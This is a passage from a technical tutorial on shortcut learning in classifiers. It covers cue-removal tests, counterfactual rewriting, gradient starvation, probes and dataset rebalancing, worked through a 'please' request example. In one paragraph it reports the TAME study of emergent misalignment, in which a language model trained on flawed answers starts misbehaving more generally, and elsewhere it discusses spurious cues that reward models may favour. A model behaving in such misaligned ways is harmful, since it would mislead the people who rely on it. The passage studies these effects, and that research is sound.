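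Counterfactual edits leave no blanks in the text, but a language model that makes them tends to correct other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a reward model, a program trained to score a language model's answers in line with human preferences. They planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the rise cannot be attributed to the change of first letter alone.

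They correct for this by rewriting the rewrite. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but still had no typos, and it scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Across the data set, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The method is valid if the side effects are equally likely in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute under test. For "please", we would compare the version without the word to a version where the same editor had put it back.

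### Measuring the change

Whatever the method, the comparison goes like this:

1. Take the test items that contain the cue, and make a version of each without it.
2. Make a control version of each item by removing a different word in the same way. The control word should resemble the cue in length, frequency and position, but should not predict the label. For "please", "now" or "today" might do, since both often stand at the edge of an utterance.
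3. Run the same classifier on all the versions.
4. Subtract item by item. Report the mean change in probability, the change in accuracy and the share of decisions that changed, each with an interval and next to the figure for the control.

The control separates the effect of losing the cue word from the effect of losing any word. *TAME* (2026) shows the value of such a control in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on flawed answers in one area starts to misbehave more generally. A Llama model gave misaligned outputs 8.6% of the time after full training, but only 0.4% of the time when training left out the 40% of the signal that an attribution method had scored highest. Leaving out a random 40% lowered the rate only to 8.0%, so the reduced amount of training explains little of the drop.

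We need all three measures because each can be misleading on its own. The two classifiers both gave "Please close the door" a 0.95 probability of being a request. Removing "please" lowered the probability to 0.90 for the first and 0.20 for the second, and only the second changed its decision. A fall to 0.55 would also have suggested heavy reliance on the word, but a count of changed decisions would have missed it.

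The drop in accuracy can understate how many decisions depend on the cue. When we delete "please", the pure "please" rule changes its decision on all 425 utterances that contained the word. That makes 400 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 37.5 points, from 87.5% to 50%. If the word had occurred in 200 requests and 200 other utterances, deleting it would have changed 400 decisions and left accuracy the same.

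Comparing each item with its own edited version also makes the estimate more precise. If b of n items go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For "please", this gives a drop of 37.5 points, with a 95% interval of ±3.3. Suppose that in a less rigid classifier, deleting the control word turns 12 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The drop is then 0.4 points, ±0.9. If we treated the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples, the interval would be ±2.9, too wide to rule out a control effect of 3 points.

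These intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test items. Another training run on the same data may produce a classifier that relies on the word to a different degree. To cover both kinds of variation, Hase and colleagues trained ten models per condition and repeatedly resampled both the items and the models.

### Splitting the drop

A fall from 87.5% to 50% could mean either that the utterances contain no other evidence or that the classifier ignores the other evidence they contain. Retrained removal helps to distinguish these cases by deleting the cue from both the training and test data and training a new classifier. If the new classifier scored 78%, for example, that would suggest that the utterances do contain other evidence and the original classifier ignored it.

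| Trained on utterances | Tested on utterances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| with "please" | with "please" | 87.5% |
| with "please" | without "please" | 50% |
| without "please" | without "please" | 78% |

The total drop of 37.5 points has two parts. The 9.5 points between 87.5% and 78% come from information lost with the word, at least for this kind of classifier and training. The 28 points between 78% and 50% come from information still in the utterances that the first classifier didn't use. If the new classifier had scored 52%, almost all of the drop would have come from lost information, and the first classifier would have had little else to learn.

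The 28 points need a caveat, because retraining also adapts a model to the edited inputs, and this effect can be large. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones, but reached 63.5% after retraining on pictures with the same damage. The original network failed because it had never been trained on pictures so damaged, not because it ignored the remaining pixels in ordinary pictures. The arithmetic above would still count 63 points as information left unused and only 13 as information lost.

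This effect should be small in the request example, because 575 of the 1,000 training utterances had no "please" and "Close the door" is an ordinary sentence. Deleting the control word is a way to check this. If the first classifier then drops 0.4 points, deleting a word cannot by itself explain much of the 28-point drop.

Masking would be a bad choice for retrained removal. *RORA* (2024) points out that a blank can reveal the word it covers. English puts negation next to an auxiliary verb, so a blank in that position probably hides a "not", and in pilot experiments models learned to exploit such traces. The problem would be worse in the request example. If we replaced every "please" with a blank, the blank would mark the same 425 utterances, and the retrained classifier could score 87.5% by using the blank as its cue.

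Hase and colleagues object that a retrained model is a different model, so its behaviour cannot explain the decisions of the first. They are right, which is why the table needs its middle row. The drop from 87.5% to 50% is evidence about our classifier, while the 78% shows what the data would have allowed. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) supports the extra effort of retraining, stating in its subtitle that measuring a variable's importance takes at least one more model.

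Someone who controls the training can also train a single model to handle both complete inputs and inputs with words removed. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The results of a removal test then apply to the model that will be used, but the method doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

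### Retraining a sign-language model without the face

*Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of removal to a model that translates American Sign Language into English. Signers use their faces as well as their hands. For instance, raised eyebrows can be the only difference between "Are Jen and Joe married?" and "Jen and Joe are married".

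Each of the 1,275 videos in the test set comes with a correct translation and one with a single error, such as "The movie starts at 8" for "The movie starts at 7". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. The researchers greyed out parts of the picture at test time. They then retrained the model with the face masked throughout to find out whether any drop in accuracy came merely from unfamiliar inputs.

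| Type of item | Everything visible | Face masked at test | Retrained without the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87% | 77% | 76% |
| Fingerspelled words | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Negation | 80% | 77% | 81% |
| Questions with "who", "when" etc. | 75% | 76% | 54% |
| "If" sentences, signed with hands and face | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| Yes/no questions, eyebrows only | 9% | 9% | 11% |

For numbers, retraining recovered none of the drop, so the drop did not happen because the grey patches were unfamiliar. The face seems to have carried information that the hands did not, perhaps because signers sometimes mouth words to tell similar signs apart. Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between training and test inputs does not explain their results.

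Two rows of the table fit that conclusion less well. Masking the face at test time did no harm on "who" and "when" questions, yet the model trained without faces did 21 points worse. The same model did 19 points better on "if" sentences. Losing information cannot by itself improve a score, so retraining must have changed something else, though the change may be no larger than the normal variation between training runs. Several runs per condition would measure that variation. The largest drops came from masking the hands, which lowered the score to 61% on numbers and 49% on fingerspelled words. Retraining did not test these drops, because the researchers retrained only without the face and without the face and body.

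The last row shows a floor effect. The model almost always chose the statement over the yes/no question, even with the eyebrows visible. An accuracy of 9% has little room to fall, so the lack of a drop adds nothing to what the low score already showed.

### UNMASK: from candidate patterns to verified edits

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole sequence from finding cues to removing them. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task, it works in six steps:

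1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Clean up.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. Merging near-duplicates left 172 patterns.
3. **Filter.** A statistical test compares each pattern with each label on 70% of a sample of 5,000 examples, with a correction for the number of tests. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the other 30%. The ten with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and frequency go on.
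4. **Screen.** Among examples that have the pattern but not the label that usually goes with it, the classifier must output that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The line of Python confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B, which does not see the intended label, must arrive at the original one. Failed edits go back with feedback.
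6. **Compare.** For each pair, subtract the classifier's probability for the associated label before the edit from the one after it. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the mean shift is a fall of more than 3 points and a paired test gives p < 0.01.

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. For each model, it confirmed the same patterns in all three training runs. Six of the ten patterns appear below.

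| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift, BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "All", "never" etc. in both sentences, with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
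| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio predicted reliance poorly. The largest shift came from a pattern with a ratio of 3.5, and the pattern with the highest ratio failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not lead to reliance.

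The principle is sound, but this case is weak support for it. The shift of −7.4 points is as large as some that the test confirmed, but the pattern is rare, so only 27 pairs were available. The t value was −1.64, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −17 to +2 points. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%. At the pipeline's stricter threshold of 0.01, the chance would be lower, and reaching 80% would take about 120 pairs. We therefore don't know whether BERT uses this pattern. The contrast between the models is better evidence for the principle, since RoBERTa's mean shift was under 3 points on the three patterns confirmed only on BERT.

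### What the edits really changed

If an edit changes the correct label, a good classifier should change its answer, and the test will wrongly count that change as reliance on the cue. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label. Among the sentence pairs, 45 of 50 had kept it, counting borderline cases such as "never" softened to "rarely" as failures. If 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into something else, a perfect classifier could show a mean shift of up to −10 points without relying on the cue. Several of the confirmed shifts are smaller than 10 points.

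Comparing the two models partly addresses this worry. Both received the same edits, and RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on MNLI, so if the edits had changed the correct labels, RoBERTa's predictions should have shifted at least as much as BERT's. On three patterns they hardly shifted, so changed labels are unlikely to explain BERT's shifts there. For the patterns confirmed on both models, the comparison gives no evidence against this explanation. A control edit that rewrites those sentences just as heavily but keeps the pattern would help.

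An edit can also replace the cue with another form of it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's printed example, the original hypothesis uses "neither", "nor" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal can be pagodas. In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form". The program marks the negation pattern as removed because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". Leftover negation would make the measured shift understate the model's reliance on negation in general.

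That same edit removed four patterns at once. When several patterns occur together, the pipeline removes them all and attributes the shift to each, so the figure is an upper limit for any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the effect of this on online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. With joint removal, the shift for interjections was −24 points on BERT. When they removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

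*DynaCF* (2026) guards against bad edits with stricter rules. It shortens an answer only if that answer is much longer than its rival, and it rejects edits that share too few words with the original, especially in mathematics and code, where a small change can make a right answer wrong. If no edit passes, the item counts as having zero sensitivity. This default is cautious for adjusting training, but in an audit it would make a model look better than the evidence supports, so the report should list such items as untested.

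### Cues in the data that train reward models

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of prompts with answers marked as chosen or rejected. In its safety section, a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the chosen answer, and apologetic words had an odds ratio of 25.5. In the mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the section on keeping to the point, the odds of rejection were about six times as high for answers of more than 300 words and for answers with more than three bullet points. In the section on precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

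These are correlations in the data, since no reward model was involved. Some may not be shortcuts. Apologies, for example, are part of how models refuse, and refusing is often the right response to a dangerous prompt. Others look like accidents, such as the names of Harry Potter houses, which had an odds ratio of 3.6 for the chosen answer.

Direct tests of reward models give mixed results on length, the best-known suspected cue. Reber and colleagues found that simply comparing the scores of long and short answers greatly overstated the effect of length, which was much smaller under double rewriting. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares long and short versions of correct answers with incorrect ones, and reports significant length effects in every reward model tested, though not in the same direction. An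 older model favoured long answers, while efforts to remove that preference can leave a model favouring short answers even when they are wrong. Finding the direction of a bias therefore requires testing the model in question.

### When removing a cue changes nothing

On two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, the pipeline found patterns such as "superb" or "excellent" for praise and "stupid" or "crap" for criticism, with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples for a removal test. BERT's mean shifts were −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2, and the test confirmed none of the patterns.

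Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. That is a good reason not to call the words shortcuts, but it does not explain why removing them had no effect. A classifier that uses "superb" as legitimate evidence should also become less confident without it. In the online comments, where insults are likewise part of what the label measures, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" shifted BERT by −67 points.

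Other explanations fit better. One is redundancy. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so one that contains "superb" probably contains other praise. But SST-2 sentences average only 19 words, and the shift there was even smaller. The editing rule may matter more. It requires a positive sentence to stay positive, so GPT-4o must express the praise another way, which gives the classifier new evidence in place of the old. The probability scale may also hide an effect, since a fall from 0.999 to 0.993 is only 0.6 percentage points but lowers the odds from 999 to 1 to about 142 to 1.

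Plain deletion, with results reported in odds as well as probabilities, would help separate these explanations. So would removing progressively more of the praise from the same review. The result also comes from one model and one training run, and it does not show that BERT ignores sentiment words. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for these patterns from BERT's activations, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%.

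Redundancy can hide a real shortcut in the same way. Suppose that the microphone clicks in exactly the 425 utterances that contain "please", and that a classifier labels an utterance a request if it detects either the word or the click. Removing only one of these cues changes nothing, but removing both lowers accuracy from 87.5% to 50%. Retrained removal of "please" alone doesn't expose the problem, because the new classifier can learn the click and score 87.5% again.

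Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until the last of a set of redundant features is removed, so they remove features in increasing amounts and look for a sudden drop. If we suspect only a few cues, we can remove each alone and then all together. If removing them together lowers accuracy by much more than the sum of the separate drops, the cues were redundant.

Removing a cue only works for cues we have thought of. If nobody has noticed the click, the 125 utterances that break the pattern can still reveal it, because the classifier gets them all wrong. If deleting the word doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy, but the classifier fails on exactly the items where the word and the label disagree, it is probably using something that occurs alongside the word. The next step is to listen to those recordings.

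## Why training settles on the easiest cue

When a removal test shows that a classifier relies on "please", the right repair depends on what else the classifier has learned. If it has learned other ways of recognising a request but gives them too little weight, adjusting the last layer may be enough. If it never learned them, the network itself needs different training.

### A reasonable inference from the training data

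Treating "please" as evidence of a request is correct on the training data, where 94% of the utterances containing the word are requests. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows, and either would give the right move for every position in the book. The training objective measures only the error on those positions, so the data and the objective don't determine which one the network learns. Learning the arrows is harmless in itself, but a network that follows them already gets every position right, so learning chess would not reduce its error.

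The request data are less one-sided, because 125 utterances break the "please" rule. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole utterance would have a lower error, so the data favour the intended rule at least slightly. Training can still produce a classifier that relies only on "please", because of how each example changes the weights.

### How one cue crowds out the others

Say the classifier gives each utterance a score f, positive for "request" and negative for "not a request", and let y be +1 for a real request and −1 otherwise. The margin m = y·f is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. The usual training objective for two labels, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^−m). If the score is a weighted sum of features, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then:

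1. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + e^m).
2. A small change in the weight wⱼ changes the margin by y·xⱼ times as much.
3. Each example therefore pulls on wⱼ with a force of y·xⱼ/(1 + e^m).

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the same for every feature in the example and equals the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Before training, the margin m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised m to 3, the factor is about 0.05, so the example's contribution to the gradient for every other weight is about a tenth of its original size. In a deep network, the same factor multiplies the gradient for every weight.

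A classifier that has learned exactly how predictive "please" is, and nothing else, would assign a request probability of 94.1% to utterances with the word and 17.4% to those without it.

| | Utterances | Pull of each, at the start | Pull of each, word learned | Total pull, word learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with "please" | 400 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 23.5 |
| Other utterances without it | 475 | 0.5 | 0.174 | 82.6 |
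| Requests without it | 100 | 0.5 | 0.826 | 82.6 |
| Other utterances with it | 25 | 0.5 | 0.941 | 23.5 |

A feature that was +1 for every request and −1 for everything else would start with a total pull of 500, which would then fall to 212. Half of the remaining pull comes from the 125 exceptions. Without exceptions, nothing would stop the margin from growing, and at a margin of 5 the total pull would be under 7. Exceptions therefore maintain the pull on other features, but a large network can memorise all 125 utterances by their accidental details, and they then stop contributing to it.

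The network learns "please" first because the word is a single input, while the intended feature has to be built from combinations of words, and at the start the network has hardly any of it to strengthen. Coded as +1 and −1, "please" starts with a pull of 0.5 × (875 − 125) = 375. If the intended feature were also a single input, it would start with a pull of 500, and its weight would grow faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified model. The cue is learned faster if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended feature, where α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. For "please", α is 0.875, so the word is learned faster if it is more than a third stronger than the intended feature. The condition is hard to check on real data because it treats both strengths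 as unknown.

### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

This crowding-out is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation*, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens between two interacting features of unequal strength in a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights.

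In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a gap of 0.1 between the groups, and a network trained on the shifted points used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. As with the request data, the network had learned to use the second feature because of the hard cases.

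A second experiment used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures, which made it the better cue. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on those pictures but only 23.7% on test pictures where colour agreed with the label 10% of the time.

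The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins small so that the examples continue to affect the weights. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. Both networks scored 9.4% on pictures with the colour but no digit, so the network trained with the penalty had also learned the colour, in addition to the shapes. This supports the explanation, although the researchers tuned the penalty on the test condition, which would not be possible in practice.

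Colour was the better cue in that experiment, but networks can rely on a cue even when it is worse. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. They gave networks one simple feature, which needed one straight piece, and many complex ones, in which the two labels alternated in five bands. Each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex ones, and scrambling all the complex features had no effect. When the simple feature was removed from the data, networks of the same kind learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

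They then made the simple feature only 95% reliable and used seven-band complex features that were still perfectly reliable. The networks again relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data, though 100% was possible. They scored 98% to nearly 100% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) makes the related point that training success, signal learning and noise fitting need not advance together.

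These data were artificial. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It argues that the syntactic part of the task dominates the gradient, so the model learns the semantic part much more slowly. The derivation uses an approximation of the loss near a minimum, so it is weak evidence about the start of training.

### A proof for a small network

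*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the whole course of training for a network with one hidden layer. Each example has d inputs, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label alone, just as no single word does in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four balanced reviews. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples, the minority group. The other inputs are noise.

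The network trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any. Learning goes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the unit pushes the score the way the shortcut points.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth of the shortcut weights, because each step adds an amount proportional to their current size. The XOR weights can also grow geometrically, but they have a much smaller head start. By the end of the phase, the output follows the third input almost entirely.
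- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Margins on the majority are now large, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly, while the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially with the margin.

The theorem covers about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. After those steps, as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, so the network behaves like the pure "please" rule.

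The proof assumes a correlation so extreme that the minority's share of the data approaches zero as d grows (λ must be much smaller than 1/log d). Only Phase II needs this assumption, but the assumption excludes data with a fixed share of exceptions, such as the 12.5% in the request example. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned XOR around step 500. The network finally classified both groups correctly, although the shortcut remained in a separate set of units.

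The shortcut stops growing because the exceptions pull against it. The two pulls cancel at a margin of γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 1.95 for λ = 0.125. For an idealised network with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar then calculate when the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight:

time = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

Here w₀ is the initial size of the XOR weight, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives:

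| Share of exceptions (λ) | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing (γ) | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.95 | 12 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 404 |

In this idealised case, rare exceptions delay learning of the intended feature but do not prevent it. A real training run may end before the network learns that feature, especially if someone stops it when validation accuracy levels off. A real network also trains on the same examples repeatedly and can memorise the exceptions in the meantime.

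Li and colleagues observed a similar order on coloured digits: the network learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut bias, and training on smaller batches weakened it. In their theory, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on batches, yet it still favoured the shortcut. The two results rest on different assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the network already has separate parts for the two features, whereas in LaBonte and Muthukumar's extreme case the part for the intended feature never develops. Smaller batches are easy to try but may not help.

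### Where the network loses the intended feature

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the layers responsible for shortcut learning. They planted shortcuts in three sets of pictures: a faint digit in the corner, a matching background behind a bird, and a link between hair colour and gender. They divided each of four types of network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. They trained some blocks on pictures with the shortcut and the others on clean pictures, then measured the error on clean test pictures.

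In the first comparison, the early blocks learn from clean pictures and the later blocks learn from pictures with the shortcut. Any improvement over a network trained entirely with the shortcut measures how much the early blocks had contributed to encoding it. In the second, the early blocks learn with the shortcut and the later blocks learn from clean pictures. The remaining extra error measures how much of the intended feature the early blocks have lost.

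Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the intended feature, though no single block accounted for the whole effect. "Shallow" is a loose description, since for hair colour and gender about 60% of the encoding arose in the last block before the final layer. The result for forgetting is clearer, since the final linear layer accounted for 67% to 88% of it when the shortcut was present in nearly all the training pictures.

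In one network, ResNet-18, the corner digits raised the error from 4.3% to 25.3%. Training only the final layer on clean pictures would have removed about 16 of those 21 percentage points, so most of the intended feature still reached the final layer in usable form.

That is encouraging for repairs, but these networks had learned general visual features from a large image collection before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. A network trained from scratch, like those of Shah and colleagues, may have much less to recover. The study also covers only images, so it doesn't show how much of the intended feature survives in a text classifier.

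### Do generative classifiers avoid the problem?

The classifiers so far have been discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given the label. For text, it takes the label first and learns to predict each following word. To classify an utterance, it computes how probable the words are under each label and picks the label that makes them more probable. Every word contributes to its loss, so even after learning to predict "please", it still has to predict the rest of the utterance.

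Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found direct evidence of this difference between discriminative and generative models on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. The cue is the mention of a demographic group. The gradient from majority examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model but rose slightly over training in the generative model. The generative model also had higher worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of cue and label where a classifier does worst.

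*Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on the same collection. Both teams also tested a hybrid that learns to predict the text first and the label last.

| Study | Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kumar and Pathak, one architecture throughout | Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| | Text first, then label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
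| | Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, large models trained from scratch | Discriminative (BERT) | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| | Text first, then label (GPT-2) | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| | Generative (GPT-2) | 90.0% | 36.7% |

Neither set of results is conclusive. About 89% of the comments are not toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would beat the 79.8% overall accuracy of Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative model. Part of that model's advantage may come from labelling more comments toxic. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, this would raise accuracy on that group whatever features the model used. Comparing the classifiers when each flags the same share of comments would show how much of the advantage remains.

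Kasa and colleagues compared classifiers that differed in architecture as well as type, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of type. They also trained each text model with a single random seed. The smallest generative model's worst-group accuracy of 0% is weak evidence of a shortcut, because its other scores are what a classifier would get by labelling everything "not toxic".

Kasa and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing. They had a language model rewrite film reviews so that praise usually appeared in Gen Z slang and criticism in Shakespearean English, then assigned the styles at random in the test. With a 90/10 split in training, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for the generative GPT-2 and about 27% for the discriminative BERT. The discriminative model also did better on the worst group in artificial numerical data, where the two networks were nearly equal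 in size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters). Their explanation is that a generative model learns the cue as part of what each label looks like, so it assigns a low probability to an example without the usual cue under its correct label.

Li, Kumar and Pathak found a generative advantage on similar artificial data, but it reversed when they made the intended feature less consistent by raising its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6. They concede that neither generative nor discriminative classifiers are better everywhere. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, which makes it more likely to learn the intended feature, but it may still give the cue more weight. Anyone considering one has to measure worst-group accuracy on their own data, and should allow for the extra computation needed to score each text once per label.

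### Checking the frozen activations

We can test directly whether a particular network has learned the missing feature. The method is to leave the network's weights as they are (frozen) and train a new linear classifier on its activations, using data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For the request classifier, it goes like this:

1. Collect labelled utterances that the network has not trained on.
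2. Take equal numbers from the four cells of the table, so that "please" occurs in half of the requests and half of the other utterances.
3. Run them through the frozen network and save the activations just before the final layer.
4. Train a logistic regression on some of these activations to predict "request", and test it on the rest.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of the network's original output on the same test utterances.

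A rule based only on the word "please" scores 50% on balanced data. If the original output also scores about 50% and the new classifier scores 78%, the activations contain information about requests that the final layer was not using. The successful probe shows only that this information is available, not that the model relies on it.

This check needs data that are balanced between groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, refitted the last layer of image and text networks, including BERT on CivilComments and MNLI. Worst-group accuracy improved mainly when the new data were better balanced between groups, and not when they had the same balance as the training set. A check on unbalanced utterances could therefore pick up "please" again and miss a feature the network had already learned.

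Balancing the set also requires a lot of data. Another 1,000 utterances like the first 1,000 would contain only 25 non-requests with "please", which limits the balanced set to 100, or 25 per cell. Even if we used all 100 for testing through cross-validation, an accuracy of 78% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so collecting extra examples for the rarest cell is worthwhile.

The linear classifier has a simplicity bias of its own. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on large weights favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. A direction with a variance of 1 incurs 25 times the penalty of a direction with a variance of 25 for the same effect on the output. If the network represents "please" strongly and the intended feature weakly, the classifier will rely more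 on the word whenever the balance is imperfect. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. When there are more activations than utterances, plain whitening can greatly inflate uninformative directions, so Holstege and colleagues use a stabilised estimate of the variances.

A low score needs more care than a high one. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful on unfamiliar data than the layer just before the output, so the check should cover several layers. Running the check on the network as it was before training on the requests also helps. If the score was already 78%, the feature came from pretraining and the new training only preserved it.

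Retrained removal helps to explain a score near 50% at every layer. If a new network trained without "please" reaches 78%, the first network probably failed to learn the other evidence, or stored it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Refitting the last layer is then unlikely to help, and the rest of the network needs retraining on different data or with a different objective. If the new network also stays near 50%, the words may not contain enough evidence. For example, transcripts omit the tone of voice that makes "You're closing the window" an order, so retraining on them cannot recover it.

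## Repairing a classifier that has only text

When the text contains enough evidence, a repair has to get the classifier to use it. The choice of repair depends first on whether the user controls data collection or has labels that record which examples contain the cue. These labels are easy to produce when the cue is a specific word, since a one-line program can find every "please", but hard when it is something like sarcasm or one annotator's style.

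Repairs are usually judged by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. The pure "please" rule misclassifies every utterance in two of the four groups formed by the word and the label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The measure is strict but noisy, because it can depend on a small group. In a test set like the one in the table, the smallest group has 25 utterances, so a score of 80% there has a margin of error of about ±16 points. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to fall below the true minimum, so it's worth reporting the size and accuracy of every group.

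### Changing the data

"Please" carries no information about the label if it is equally common in requests and other utterances. To make it equally common in our table with the fewest new recordings, we would add about 336 requests without the word and 411 other utterances with it.

Without new recordings, we could keep 25 utterances per group and throw away the other 900, or keep everything and weight the groups equally. With equal weighting, each non-request with "please" counts 19 times as much as each one without it, and the weighted data are only about as informative as 290 equally weighted utterances. A large network can also memorise the 25 non-requests with "please", whatever their weight.

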